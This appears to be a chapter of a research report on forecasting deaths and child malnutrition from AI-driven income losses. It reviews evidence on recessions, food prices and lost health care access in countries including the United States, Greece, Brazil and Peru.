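The national death rate had been falling for decades, but the decline slowed after the Great Recession. Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge that a nationwide effect of the recession could be one reason, though their other evidence points in the opposite direction. In US data for 1969–2019, mortality was lower in years of high unemployment, by even more than the local comparison implies.

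Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Profili (2026) have since estimated the national effect in a different way in *The Impact of the Great Recession on Mortality*, using a dynamic factor model, which identifies movements shared by many data series. They found that national mortality fell by about 2 percent for at least ten years, according to EconoTimes' *NBER Paper Estimates Great Recession Cut U.S. Average Annual Age-Adjusted Mortality* (2026). This is close to the original 2.3 percent, which makes a large missing intercept less likely for the Great Recession but does not rule one out for deeper slumps. A study of almost three dozen countries over 200 years, cited in the 2024 draft, found that small recessions were associated with lower mortality and large ones with higher mortality.

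The shared effects of NAFTA include cheaper goods and new export markets. *NAFTA and Mortality* (2026), a post on a trade-law blog, criticizes the study's title because the study measures only competition from Mexican imports. The post also raises the question of what happened to death rates in Mexico, where factories may have gained the jobs that American ones lost. AI differs in this respect because when a computer takes over a clerk's task, no clerk in another country earns a wage for doing it.

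In a November 2026 talk, *Great Recessions, Killer Trade Deals*, Finkelstein (2026) argued that the health benefits of NAFTA's nationwide economic gains were "minuscule at best". The calculation in the paper supports this. According to an earlier trade model, NAFTA raised average real wages by about 0.11 percent. Even if richer people live longer entirely because of their money, a gain that small would reduce a 45-year-old man's loss of life expectancy only from 0.093 to 0.090 percent.

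The blog post also suggests that weak social policy, rather than imports, may have caused the deaths, and proposes comparing the United States with Canada, which also faced Mexican competition. That comparison would be worth doing. One of the NAFTA study's authors has pointed to Denmark as a country that supports and retrains displaced workers, but the Danish example is not very encouraging, since mortality among Danish workers also rose sharply after plant closures.

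The missing intercept is probably a much greater problem for AI than it was for NAFTA. AI could lower prices, improve medical care and make people anxious about their jobs across an entire country, and these shared effects could easily be larger than a 0.11 percent rise in wages. Office jobs also exist almost everywhere, so differences between places may be small compared with the change they share. A future study might find that mortality fell slightly in cities with many clerks relative to cities with few, even though the national toll rose.

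## Child deaths and malnutrition when incomes fall or food prices rise

The Great Recession lowered the death rate in the United States, mostly among the elderly. But in low-income countries, economic crises generally raise deaths among young children and the elderly, World Bank economists Shapira, de Walque and Friedman (2021) write in *Projecting excess infant mortality in low- and middle-income countries*. A forecast for a fragile economy therefore needs separate estimates of how child deaths and malnutrition respond to lost income and to food prices.

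### Matching births to national income

Researchers use the Demographic and Health Surveys, in which women in poorer countries report the date of each birth and, if the child died, the age at death. A woman interviewed in 2014 might report a son who was born in 2009 and died at four months. The researcher codes that birth as 1, codes births where the child lived to a first birthday as 0, and matches each birth to the country's GDP per person that year. One survey can cover a decade or more this way, including recessions that ended long before the interviews.

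Shapira and colleagues did this for 5.2 million births in 83 countries and fitted the equation

D = α + β log(GDP) + γ₁t + γ₂t² + γ₃t³ + ε

D is the 1 or 0, t is the year, and ε is everything the equation leaves out. Each country has its own α, which accounts for lasting differences such as climate. The terms in t fit a smooth curve over the years, which accounts for gradual progress such as the spread of vaccines. β measures whether more infants die in years when GDP is below its usual path.

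For low-income countries, β is about −48 deaths per 1,000 births. A 1 percent fall in GDP lowers its logarithm by about 0.01, so infant mortality rises by 0.48 deaths per 1,000 births. A 10 percent fall lowers the logarithm by 0.105, so infant mortality rises by 5.0 deaths per 1,000 births.

Mothers can forget or misdate births, especially distant ones. Shapira and colleagues normally limited their data to the ten years before each survey, and got similar results using five or fifteen years. The surveys also miss the babies of women who have since died, so they probably undercount infant deaths in a crisis that kills mothers too.

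A change in who has children can also distort infant mortality figures during a downturn. If better-off couples delay having a baby until the economy recovers, a larger share of babies will have poor mothers, and infant mortality will rise even if no family's baby is in more danger than before.

### How many more infants die

In *Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality in the Developing World* (2009), Baird, Friedman and Schady addressed that problem by accounting for each mother's characteristics, such as her education. Across 1.7 million births in 59 countries, they found that a 1 percent fall in GDP per person was associated with 0.24 to 0.40 more infant deaths per 1,000 births. In a 2007 draft, Baird and colleagues concluded that the timing of births did not explain the link.

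Shapira and colleagues found a smaller effect in newer data. Using the same equation that gave 0.40 in the earlier study, they got 0.23 for all low- and middle-income countries together. They suggest that the larger set of countries may explain the drop, or that families and health systems have become better at coping. The effect is smaller in richer countries, falling from 0.48 in low-income countries to 0.24 in lower-middle-income countries and 0.16 in upper-middle-income countries. These figures come from drafts submitted for peer review, so forecasters should check them against the published paper.

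The 95 percent confidence interval for β in low-income countries runs from about 0.13 to 0.83. When Shapira and colleagues projected a year's deaths across 128 countries, uncertainty about β changed the total by 58 percent, compared with about 6 percent in either direction for uncertainty about economic growth and the number of births. But growth forecasts for the current year are much more reliable than forecasts of AI job losses, so uncertainty about the size of the shock will also matter in an AI forecast.

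A forecaster also has to decide whether to apply these figures as deaths per 1,000 births or as percentages. In the upper-middle-income sample, which goes back to the 1980s, infant mortality averaged 37 per 1,000, so an extra 0.16 deaths was an increase of 0.43 percent. By 2019 the rate in those countries was 11, so the same 0.16 would be an increase of 1.5 percent. In low-income countries, where the rate was 85 in the sample and 48 in 2019, an extra 0.48 deaths would be an increase of 1.0 percent instead of 0.56 percent.

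The percentages seem the better choice for the central forecast, because the number of extra deaths per 1,000 appears to have fallen as infant mortality fell, as it would if the percentage were constant. The change in the set of countries could also explain this, so it would be reasonable to use the deaths per 1,000 for a high forecast.

Other methods give somewhat lower percentages. *The impact of economic recession on maternal and infant mortality* (Ensor, Cooper and colleagues, 2010) looked at changes over five-year periods in seven low- and middle-income countries, including Brazil, Russia and Thailand. A 10 percent fall in GDP per person was associated with 1.4 more infant deaths per 1,000 births, an increase of about 2 percent, and with an 8.5 percent increase in maternal deaths. An economy can crash and recover within five years, so this method will miss some of the harm from short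 recessions.

*Estimated impact of the 2020 economic downturn on under-5 mortality* (Cardona, Millward and colleagues, 2022) covers 129 countries. Its results imply that a 1 percent fall in GDP raises under-5 mortality by about 0.29 percent, or about 0.4 percent without control variables, which include immunization and the number of doctors. The equation has no time trend, so these estimates partly reflect that most countries have become both richer and healthier over the past thirty years. Some of the health improvement would have happened without the growth.

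The death counts in that study are far too high for forecasters to use. Cardona and colleagues put annual under-5 deaths at 19.2 million, while Shapira and colleagues expected about 4 million infant deaths in nearly the same countries. Cardona and colleagues apparently multiplied deaths per birth by the number of children under 5, which is about five years' worth of births. The mistake inflates the extra deaths and the baseline by the same factor, so it does not affect the percentages.

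Baird and colleagues found that girls' mortality is more sensitive than boys' to changes in GDP, mainly when GDP falls. A plausible explanation is that parents who can't afford food and treatment for every child put their sons first. Headey and Ruel note in *Economic shocks predict increases in child wasting prevalence* (2022) that earlier research on India also found that girls suffer more in hard times. Forecasters should assume a larger effect on girls only where parents strongly prefer sons.

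### Whether small losses cause deaths

It is unclear whether small falls in income increase infant deaths in middle-income countries. Schady and Smitz (2010), in *Aggregate economic shocks and infant mortality*, estimated the effect separately for each country in a mainly middle-income group. In most of them, infant mortality either did not follow the economy or fell when the economy shrank. It rose consistently only when GDP fell by 15 percent or more. Schady had also worked on the 59-country study, which reached a different conclusion.

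If losses below 15 percent of GDP caused no infant deaths, most forecasts of harm from AI would change. The largest of the direct losses calculated earlier for the Philippines, Malawi, Zambia and Kenya was 4.4 percent of GDP, so none of them would cause any infant deaths.

A hypothetical lower-middle-income country has a million births a year. A forecaster gives a 90 percent chance to a 2 percent fall in its GDP and a 10 percent chance to a 20 percent fall.

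| Assumption | Deaths if GDP falls 2 percent | Deaths if GDP falls 20 percent | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every loss does harm | 480 | 5,300 | 960 |
| Only losses of 15 percent or more do harm | 0 | 5,300 | 530 |

The threshold almost halves the expected toll, and all the remaining deaths come from the unlikely disaster. The threshold also makes averages misleading. The average fall in GDP here is 3.8 percent, well below the threshold, so a forecaster who used only that figure would predict no deaths.

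As income losses grow, child deaths probably rise gradually at first and then faster, with no sharp threshold, because some families run out of savings after a small loss and others only after a large one. The 2007 draft by Baird and colleagues supports this, since they found that the link between GDP and infant deaths was especially strong in large contractions. They calculated that such contractions may have caused more than a million excess deaths in developing countries since 1980.

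Small effects are also hard to detect in one country. If the infant mortality rate is 37 per 1,000 births, a survey that records 1,000 births a year will find about 37 infant deaths a year. Chance alone can move that number to 25 or 49, while a 5 percent fall in GDP would add about one death. Researchers could miss the effect in every country they studied, even if it were real in all of them.

Chance is a less convincing explanation if infant mortality actually falls in recessions. Some middle-income countries may have become healthy enough that small recessions do no harm. In the seven rich countries that Ensor and colleagues studied, a 10 percent fall in income was associated with about 3 more infant deaths per 1,000 births between 1936 and 1965, but they found no significant link after 1965. Average infant mortality was 35 per 1,000 births in the last period with a link and 18 in the first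 period without one.

As a rough rule, then, forecasters should assume that even small income losses cause deaths where infant mortality is above about 35 per 1,000 live births. Where it is below about 20, they could reasonably assume a 50% chance that small losses cause no deaths, which halves the expected deaths from a small shock. Rich countries also expanded public health care in those decades, so a country with low infant mortality but expensive clinics might still be vulnerable.

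The effects of AI could build up over several years. If GDP ends up 4 percent further below its expected path each year, the gap reaches 15 percent after four years, although no single year's loss comes close to the threshold. The total loss would probably still harm families who have already sold their livestock or borrowed from relatives. National averages can also hide severe losses. If a tenth of families, with average incomes, lose 20 percent of their income and everyone else loses nothing, national income falls by only 2 percent.

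### Wasting and stunting

Many more children become malnourished than die. In their 2022 study, Headey and Ruel linked the weights and heights of 1.26 million children under 5 in 52 countries to how far economic growth in the year before each survey was above or below the country's long-term average. When gross national income per person fell by 10 percent, wasting rose by 14.4 percent the following year. When they used GDP instead, the rise was 17.8 percent. Severe wasting, a weight more than three standard deviations below the reference median for the child's height, rose by 22 to 29 percent.

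These percentages apply to each country's usual level of wasting. In a country where 5 percent of children are normally wasted, a 10 percent fall in income would add 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points. Where 20 percent are wasted, it would add 2.9 to 3.6 points. Headey and Ruel assumed this proportional effect in their equation, reasoning that children who are already thin need to lose less weight to count as wasted. The estimates are imprecise, with an interval of 4 to 31 percent for the GDP figure.

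Worse diets seem to be part of the cause. A 10 percent fall in national income was associated with a fall of about 19 percent in the share of young children who had eaten from at least four of seven food groups the day before. Only meat and fish consumption fell significantly. The evidence on diarrhea and fever was inconclusive.

Researchers can learn little from national income about which families lost money. In *Early life exposure to economic shocks and association with childhood malnutrition*, Silva, Paixão and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem for 1.64 million children in 68 countries. They ranked households by possessions, split them into ten groups, and matched each group to the same tenth of the national income distribution in the World Inequality Database. A child in the poorest tenth therefore counts as exposed to an economic shock if the incomes of the poorest tenth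 fell that year, even if the whole economy grew.

In years when incomes fell, child wasting was 5.4 percent higher and severe wasting 12.7 percent higher. In a country with the study's average wasting rate of 11.1 percent, a 5.4 percent increase would raise the rate to 11.7 percent. Silva and colleagues included any fall in income, however small, so 50.3 percent of the children counted as exposed. The 5.4 percent figure therefore describes an ordinary bad year and is unsuitable for forecasting a severe crisis.

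Larger income losses did not consistently come with larger increases in wasting. The increase was 9.5 percent for income falls of more than 5 percent but only 6.0 percent for falls of more than 10 percent. The comparison group may be one reason. Silva and colleagues compared children whose group lost more than 10 percent of its income with all other children, including those whose group lost 8 or 9 percent. If those children were also thinner than usual, the comparison would understate the harm from the largest losses.

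Stunting rose with the size of the income loss. It was 1.9 percent more common among children born in a year when their group's income fell by more than 1 percent, 3.3 percent more common after a fall of more than 5 percent, and 6.1 percent more common after a fall of more than 10 percent.

The data are rough because the income database fills gaps for some countries with figures from similar ones, and a household's possessions are an imperfect guide to its income. The results also depend on which survey years are included. When Silva and colleagues left out surveys from before 2000 and after 2019, the increase in wasting doubled to 11.6 percent and the increase in severe wasting rose to 22.2 percent. They regard these results as similar to the main ones, but a forecast based on them would be very different.

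Malnutrition can also come from eating too much of the wrong food. Children whose families lost income in every year from conception to their second birthday were 30 percent more likely to be both stunted and overweight at ages 2 to 4. Only 2.4 percent of children in the study were both, but a forecast based only on the number of thin children would miss them.

Calculating deaths from the increase in wasting can easily lead to double counting. Headey and Ruel cite research in which severely wasted children were 11.6 times as likely to die before their fifth birthday as children who were not wasted, and moderately wasted children 3.4 times as likely. If 4 percent of children are severely wasted, 7 percent are moderately wasted, and income falls by 10 percent, the smaller of the two sets of estimates implies that the extra wasting alone would raise deaths by about 7 percent. For the same fall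 in income, the birth histories imply an increase of only 4 to 6 percent in infant deaths from all causes.

The wasting calculation probably overestimates deaths because illness both makes children thin and kills them, so some of those children would have died even at a normal weight. The estimates from birth histories already include the deaths that wasting does cause. A forecast should use only one of the two methods, since adding their results would count those deaths twice.

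### Food prices, farmers and buyers

AI job losses could make food more expensive by weakening a country's currency, as described earlier for countries that lose export income. A rise in food prices hurts people who buy food and helps people who sell it. The economist Angus Deaton proposed a simple way to estimate the immediate effect on a household:

percentage change in real income = percentage change in price × (food sold − food bought) / income

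If food prices rise 10 percent, a landless farm laborer who has an income of 100 and spends 60 on food loses 6 percent of that income. With the same income, a farmer who sells 70 worth of food and buys 20 gains 5 percent, and a farmer with a small plot who sells 20 and buys 40 loses 2 percent. Most poor households buy more food than they sell, so most of them lose at first.

Higher food prices can have quite a different effect after a year or two. Farmers who get better prices plant more and hire more workers, which raises rural wages. *Food inflation and child undernutrition in low and middle income countries* (Headey and Ruel, 2023) reports that studies that allow time for these changes tend to find that higher food prices reduce poverty in mostly rural economies. A city family that has just lost a call-center wage would gain little from this. Infants may also die before wages rise.

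Headey and Ruel compared 1.27 million children in 44 countries and found that a 5 percent rise in real food prices over three months raised wasting by 9 percent and severe wasting by 14 percent. Wasting rose by 15 percent among children whose families owned none of five basic assets, such as electricity or a refrigerator, and by 6 percent among other children. In rural areas, it rose by 16 percent in families without farmland and by 9 percent in families with some. It rose by 29 percent among boys in rural families with neither farmland nor any of the five assets.

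Babies under six months old were also more likely to be wasted after prices rose. Since many of them would have been living mainly on breast milk, this suggests their mothers had eaten badly during pregnancy. A 5 percent price rise during pregnancy or the first year of life raised stunting at ages 2 to 4 by 1.6 to 1.8 percent. A forecast of the effects of food prices should therefore include pregnant women.

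City children were less sensitive than rural children to food prices but more sensitive to a fall in national income. Headey and Ruel suggest that farming holds up fairly well in a recession because people still have to eat. If offices in the capital close because of AI, malnutrition may appear first in nearby poor neighborhoods. If the currency then falls, rural families without land may suffer more.

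Higher food prices also increased wasting about twice as much among boys (11 percent) as among girls (6 percent). This seems to conflict with the finding that more girls die when GDP falls. Too few girls die to explain the gap, although surveys leave out those who have died, which would make girls look healthier. With 13 percent of children wasted, the gap amounts to 6 or 7 children per 1,000, while a 10 percent fall in GDP kills only about 2 to 5 infants per 1,000. Girls may die more often for reasons unrelated to their weight, such as receiving less medical care.

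Forecasters can easily misuse these estimates because "real" food prices are food prices relative to overall prices. Suppose a currency falls and import prices rise by 10 percent. Families spend half their money on food and half on other things. Half of the food and a quarter of the other things are imported. Food prices rise by 5 percent, but overall prices rise by 3.75 percent, so real food prices rise by only 1.2 percent. The estimate then implies about 2 percent more wasting. A forecaster who used the 5 percent figure would predict 9 percent more. The general loss of purchasing power still harms families, but it belongs in the income part of the forecast.

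Local increases can be much larger than the international average. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, wasting rose from 18.8 percent of children in 2006 to 28.0 percent in 2009 as food prices climbed, according to *Food Price Spikes Are Associated with Increased Malnutrition among Children*. In low-income households it rose from 18.4 to 29.4 percent. Stunting kept falling, so a general decline in child health does not explain the change. But comparing two years can't separate the effect of prices from the effects of other changes, including disease and weather.

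### Checking that lost income is the cause

A drought or a war can cut incomes and also kill children in other ways, which would make lost income look more harmful than it is. Headey and Ruel adjusted for rainfall, temperature and battle deaths, and their results for wasting changed little. Silva and colleagues adjusted for national emergencies caused by natural disasters and war, and their results were also similar. These checks make the link more credible, but there may be other, unmeasured causes.

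The decline of the New England textile industry in the early twentieth century is probably the closest historical match for permanent job losses where infant mortality is high. According to *Early-life local labor market conditions and old-age male mortality*, infant mortality rose by about 2.9 per 1,000 births in the counties that depended most on textiles, relative to other counties. The average rate was 80 per 1,000, close to the average in the low-income countries that Shapira and colleagues studied. Birth rates did not change significantly. The figures cover a limited set of counties.

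Cash-transfer experiments can provide a more direct check. If a lottery decides which poor families receive money, droughts and epidemics affect recipients and non-recipients equally, so a later difference in infant deaths must come from the cash or from chance. A forecaster can convert the result into an elasticity. For example, if the money raises a family's income by 20 percent for a year and infant mortality falls from 50 to 47 per 1,000, a 6 percent drop, the elasticity is −0.3.

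An experiment would need about 80,000 births in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. If a trial with a few thousand births finds no effect on infant deaths, that is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

Even a very large cash trial can't measure everything that happens in a recession. A government that loses tax revenue may have to cut clinics, which stay open during a trial, so a trial would tend to give a lower elasticity than national data. It could also give a higher one, because the effect of losing money is not simply the reverse of the effect of gaining it. A family that receives a lump sum shortly before a birth can spend it on a hospital delivery, whereas a family that loses a wage may protect the baby by cutting other spending first.

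### Using the estimates for AI

Most of these estimates are based on GDP, but AI could reduce wages without reducing GDP. In the Philippine outsourcing industry's slower scenario, revenue rises while employment falls, so a formula based on GDP would predict fewer infant deaths. Where data exist, a forecaster should use the fall in household income instead. This substitution is imperfect because the published estimates also include the effects of weaker public services.

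The harm to children also depends on which households lose income. Silva and colleagues found no increase in wasting among the richest fifth of households when their incomes fell, but it rose by about 7 percent in both the poorest fifth and the second-richest fifth. Many call-center and office workers in poor countries belong to the better-off groups. If only the richest fifth lost income, the national estimates would overstate the harm to children. The harm would be greater if those families dismissed a maid, stopped sending money to relatives or paid less tax.

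The equation that Shapira and colleagues used removes gradual changes, so it measures the effect of sudden ones. This makes it a poor guide to the Kenyan example, in which the loss builds up over ten years. The figure from Cardona and colleagues is probably more suitable there because it reflects long-term growth.

In the table below, the ranges for infant mortality and for wasting after a fall in income are 95 percent confidence intervals. They do not include uncertainty about whether AI displacement will have effects similar to those of past shocks, so a forecaster should widen them.

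| Outcome and cause | Elasticity | Range | Source | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant mortality, GDP per person | −0.56 | −0.15 to −0.97 | Shapira and colleagues | Low-income countries, sudden losses |
| Infant mortality, GDP per person | −0.39 | −0.21 to −0.57 | Shapira and colleagues | Lower-middle-income countries, sudden losses |
| Infant mortality, GDP per person | −0.43 | −0.07 to −0.79 | Shapira and colleagues | Upper-middle-income countries; possibly zero for losses under 15 percent |
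| Under-5 mortality, GDP per person | −0.29 | About −0.4 without controls | Cardona and colleagues | Low- and middle-income countries, slow losses |
| Wasting, national income per person | −1.4 to −1.8 | −0.4 to −3.1 | Headey and Ruel | The year after a sudden loss; larger in cities |
| Severe wasting, national income per person | −2.2 to −2.9 | −0.6 to −5.3 | Headey and Ruel | The year after a sudden loss |
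| Wasting, real food prices | 1.8 | 1.2 for families with some assets, 3.0 for those with none | Headey and Ruel | Price rises over three months; larger in rural areas |
| Stunting at ages 2 to 4, real food prices | 0.3 to 0.4 | Higher for severe stunting | Headey and Ruel | Price rises in pregnancy or the first year of life |

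## How people lose access to health care in an economic crisis

The estimates of how many infants die when GDP falls already include deaths from weaker health services. A forecaster who uses household income instead, or who wants to count adult deaths, has to estimate the loss of care separately. People can go without care because they lose their insurance or can't afford treatment that is still available (the demand side), or because clinics have no nurses or medicine (the supply side). Unemployment insurance can help families pay for care, but it doesn't provide clinics with staff or medicine. *The differential impact of economic recessions on health systems in middle-income settings* (Andrietta, Levi and colleagues, 2020) describes the evidence from poorer countries as scant, so much of the evidence below comes from the United States, Europe and Brazil.

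### Insurance that ends with the job

Almost two-thirds of Americans get health insurance through an employer. *Comparison of Unemployment-Related Health Insurance Coverage Changes in Medicaid Expansion vs Nonexpansion* (Benitez, 2022) followed 16,231 adults who had worked throughout 2019, some of whom lost jobs in 2020. Some states had expanded Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, to cover more adults. Among workers who started with private insurance, job loss raised the uninsured share by 2.9 percentage points in those states and by 10.7 points in the others. The difference between the two groups of states narrowly missed statistical significance.

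Both figures probably understate the problem. The survey counts people as insured if they had coverage at any point in the year, so a worker who lost a job and its insurance in April 2020 still counts as insured for 2020. Benitez also left out people under 27, because young Americans can stay on a parent's plan until 26. AI seems to have affected 22- to 25-year-olds most so far, and this rule gives them some protection that older workers lack.

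A forecaster can estimate how many deaths result from lost insurance by using a study by Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer of 37.5 million low-income adults, summarized in NBER's *Medicaid's Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* (2025). Medicaid expansion raised enrollment by 12 percentage points and lowered mortality by 2.5 percent. If all the benefit went to the new enrollees, their risk of death fell by 2.5 / 0.12, or about 21 percent.

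Suppose that losing insurance does the reverse and raises the risk of death by 27 percent (1 / 0.79), and that 100,000 displaced workers would otherwise have an annual risk of 3 in 1,000. Lost insurance would then cause about 9 extra deaths a year if 10,700 of them become uninsured, or about 2 if 2,900 do. A death rate 10 percent higher among all 100,000 would mean 30 extra deaths a year. On these assumptions, lost insurance explains less than a third of the extra deaths that follow job loss in the United States. Studies of mass layoffs already include the deaths from lost insurance, so adding them to a forecast based on those studies would count them twice.

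In Greece, workers lost their social health insurance after a year of unemployment, according to *Can people afford to pay for health care?* (Chletsos and Economou, 2025), a study for the World Health Organization. Unemployment rose from 8 percent in 2008 to 27 percent in 2014, and about a fifth of the population, more than 2 million people, ended up without this insurance. Many were self-employed and could no longer afford the contributions.

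A time limit like this would do more harm if AI displaced many workers at once. In Levy Yeyati's model, when 5 percent of the workforce is waiting for a new job, the average wait is just over two years, so most people would still be out of work when their insurance ran out. Graduates who can't find work might never qualify for the insurance.

### Fees and postponed treatment

Even in Europe, where most countries have broad public coverage, losing a job makes people somewhat more likely to go without care. *The Great Recession and inequalities in access to health care* estimates that for every 1,000 people who lose their jobs, about 27 lose access to care they need. Adjusting for demographic differences lowers the figure to 14, and adjusting for health as well makes little further difference.

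*Use of outpatient healthcare services before and after the onset of unemployment* found that people in Finland also used less outpatient care once they became unemployed, despite the country's public health system, because they lost the services their employers had provided. Some of the lost visits may have been for things an unemployed person doesn't need, such as a sick note, so the drop does not necessarily mean worse health.

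The change was much larger in Greece, where the government raised fees while incomes were falling. *Medium-term impact of the economic crisis on mortality, health-related behaviours and access* (Filippidis, Gerovasili and colleagues, 2017) compared national surveys of about 1,000 adults each. The share who went without needed care in the past year rose from 10.0 percent in 2010 to 21.9 percent in 2015. Cost was the main reason for the increase. The share who blamed cost rose from 3.4 to 12.2 percent, while the share who blamed distance, opening hours or waiting times rose from 2.8 to 4.5 percent.

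Families also postpone care for their children. *Out-of-pocket expenditures on child health during an economic recession in Brazil* compared children born in Pelotas in 2004 and 2015. The 2014–2016 recession lowered the chance that a family spent anything on a one-year-old's health, apart from insurance, by 34 percent, and the chance that it paid for health insurance by 37 percent. Families who did spend spent 15 percent more, perhaps because they waited until a child was seriously ill. The two groups were born 11 years apart, so other changes could explain part of the difference.

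A forecaster who tracks only medical bills can miss people who have given up on treatment. Chletsos and Economou call health spending "catastrophic" if it takes more than 40 percent of what a household has left after basic food, housing and utilities. A family that spends 1,000 euros a month, 800 of it on basic needs, passes the limit when it pays more than 80 euros for care. If the family stops buying medicine, it no longer counts as having catastrophic spending. Forecasters should therefore always report this measure alongside the share of people who go without care.

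### How lost wages reach the health budget

After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia's weaker currency made imported medicines more expensive while lower tax revenue forced the government to cut health spending, according to *Political motivation as a key driver for universal health coverage*. Public clinics ran short of medicines and equipment but still charged fees, and the crisis pushed 36 million more people into absolute poverty.

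In Greece, public health spending per person nearly halved between 2009 and 2014. The government cut health workers' pay and was slow to reimburse pharmacies, and the number of hospitals and medical centers fell from 317 in 2005 to 280 in 2016, according to *Trends of Mortality in Greece Prior to and During Its Current Financial Crisis*.

AI displacement could start the same process through payroll and income taxes. Suppose a country loses 3 percent of its jobs, all of them formal, and that one job in five is formal. That is 15 percent of formal jobs. If a third of the displaced workers find another formal job, the number of people paying payroll and income tax falls by 10 percent. With invented figures for a health budget of 100, the loss passes through in four steps:

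1. Payroll contributions supply 40 of the 100. They fall by 10 percent, so the budget loses 4.
2. General revenue supplies the other 60. Income tax is a quarter of general revenue, which therefore falls by 2.5 percent. The government owes 30 percent of its original revenue to creditors, so it has to cut everything else by 3.6 percent. Health loses another 2.1.
3. Salaries take 60 of the budget, and the ministry does not cut them in the first year. The whole loss of 6.1 comes out of the 40 it spends on medicines, fuel and equipment, a cut of 15 percent.
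4. The currency weakens and imported medicines cost 10 percent more. If the medicine budget has also fallen by 15 percent, clinics can buy 23 percent less.

A net loss of 2 percent of the country's jobs has cut its imported medicines by almost a quarter. The result depends heavily on how the country pays for health care. If the whole health budget came from general revenue, it would lose 3.6 instead of 6.1. The government could also borrow, or it could tax the profits that replace the lost wages, which would be easier in a country where AI companies are based than in one that buys their software.

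Cuts in foreign aid are a separate risk. If donors supply 40 percent of a health budget and cut their support by a fifth, the budget falls by 8 percent. Donors often pay for particular programs, so the entire loss could fall on one service, such as HIV treatment.

### Infant deaths when the health system collapses

Peru had one of the worst recorded crises of this kind. *The Permanent Effects of Recessions on Child Health* (Agüero and Valdivia) reports that the economy shrank by more than 10 percent in both 1988 and 1989 and another 7 percent in 1990, while hyperinflation raised prices by more than 1 million percent between 1985 and 1990. *Child Health and Economic Crisis in Peru* (Paxson and Schady 2005) found that infant mortality rose by about 25 deaths per 1,000 births, or about 17,000 additional deaths. The paper could not establish the exact cause, but the collapse of public and private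 health spending seems to have been important.

A forecast based on the usual relationship between income and infant mortality would have missed most of the deaths that Paxson and Schady found. Agüero and Valdivia estimated that relationship by comparing siblings born at different points in the economic cycle, to keep differences between mothers from distorting the result. They found that a 1 percent fall in GDP per person raised infant mortality by 0.30 to 0.39 percent. Infant mortality averaged 61 per 1,000 births in their sample, so a 25 percent fall in GDP per person would add only 5 to 7 deaths per 1,000 births. The much larger rise in Paxson and Schady's study suggests that the harm accelerates when families lose their income and their clinics together, although hyperinflation may have done some of the damage in other ways.

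Greek infant mortality fell by 2.1 percent annually before the crisis but rose by 26 percent during it, according to Filippidis and colleagues. The share of babies with a low birth weight hardly changed. That share would probably have risen if hunger during pregnancy had been the main cause, so worse care around birth seems a more likely explanation.

### Adult deaths in Brazil's recession

The best evidence on adults in a middle-income country comes from Brazil. *Effect of economic recession and impact of health and social protection expenditures* (Hone, Mirelman and colleagues, 2019) compared quarterly death rates in 5,565 municipalities with state unemployment rates from 2012 to 2017. The study removed long-term trends from both series to test whether death rates rose above trend when unemployment did.

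In Brazil, each percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with 0.50 more deaths per 100,000 adults per quarter (95 percent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.91). The increase was mainly among men, people aged 30 to 59, and Black and mixed-race people. Hone and colleagues attribute 31,415 deaths to higher unemployment over the period.

Two of the study's other figures could mislead a forecaster. Hone and colleagues say mortality rises 1.4 percent for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, but they appear to have divided a yearly increase by a quarterly death rate of 143 per 100,000. (If 143 were the yearly rate, Brazil would need more than 800 million adults to have its 1.2 million adult deaths a year.) The correct figure is about 0.35 percent. Their range for total deaths, 29,698 to 33,132, is also far too narrow. If the total scales with the estimated effect, the confidence interval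 for that effect implies roughly 6,000 to 57,000 deaths.

Even at 0.35 percent, the Brazilian result is an increase in mortality, whereas in the United States each percentage-point rise in unemployment during the Great Recession lowered mortality by about 0.5 percent. Lost access to care could explain part of the difference. During Brazil's recession, clinics closed or ran out of medicines, and staff were paid late. Most of the additional deaths were from cardiovascular disease and cancer, which often require continuous treatment.

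But Hone and colleagues did not show that lost care caused the deaths. Their estimate hardly changed when they accounted for the number of clinics, hospital beds and private insurance plans in each municipality. If closures or lost insurance had been the main cause, the estimate should have shrunk. Those counts would not capture shortages of medicine or unpaid staff, so both remain possible causes.

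### Why some deaths come years later

The time between losing care and dying depends on the condition. A woman who bleeds heavily after giving birth can die within hours if nobody treats her. Someone who stops taking blood pressure medicine may have a stroke next month, in ten years or never. The delays below are rough judgments.

| Care that people lose | What happens without it | When most of the deaths occur |
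|---|---|---|
| Childbirth and newborn care | Bleeding, infection or breathing problems go untreated | Hours to weeks |
| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | Blood chemistry becomes dangerously unbalanced | Days to weeks |
| HIV treatment | The virus multiplies again and gradually weakens the immune system | Months to several years |
| Tuberculosis diagnosis | Patients stay ill for longer and infect others | Months to years for patients, over a decade for people they infect |
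| Treatment for blood pressure and heart disease | The risk of stroke and heart attack rises | Months to many years |

The harm a recession does through tuberculosis can take particularly long to appear because an infected person can stay healthy for years before falling ill. In *Tuberculosis control and economic recession*, Reeves, Basu and colleagues (2015) studied 21 European Union countries, which had been detecting about 85 percent of cases. Detection fell by about 5 percent in 2008–2011, while treatment success did not change. In their model, the missed cases and the recession raise tuberculosis deaths by up to 3 percent for more than a decade.

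Brazilian data are consistent with a delay. *Trends in tuberculosis incidence and mortality coefficients in Brazil, 2011–2019* found that new tuberculosis cases fell by 1.9 percent a year until 2015 and then rose by 2.4 percent a year until 2019, while mortality stayed roughly flat. A forecaster who looked only at deaths in 2019 would have seen little effect from the recession. Deaths rose by 6.5 percent a year from 2021 to 2023, but *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on tuberculosis mortality in Brazil* attributes this to delayed effects of the pandemic.

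The benefits of insurance also take time to appear. The fall in mortality after Medicaid expansion grew over several years, reaching nearly 6 percent by the seventh year. If the harm from losing coverage grows in a similar way, a three-year forecast would capture only part of it.

Delay may help explain why Filippidis and colleagues found no significant change in Greece's overall mortality trend, even though the share of people going without care doubled. Mortality kept falling by about 1 percent a year. Greeks also smoked less and had fewer fatal traffic accidents, which would have offset some of the harm. Mortality rose by 3.4 percent in 2015, the last year studied, but a change in a single year could be due to chance. The number of deaths for each person who goes without care clearly varies, so a forecaster has to know which services people have lost. The Lives Saved Tool, a model of maternal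 and child deaths, requires the same information.

### What protects access

Public insurance that doesn't depend on having a job is probably the best-supported protection. The Medicaid studies suggest that it reduces coverage losses and deaths. Chletsos and Economou recommend that Greece give every resident the same benefits, as Czechia does and France has done since 2000. Such a system would also cover young people who have never found a job.

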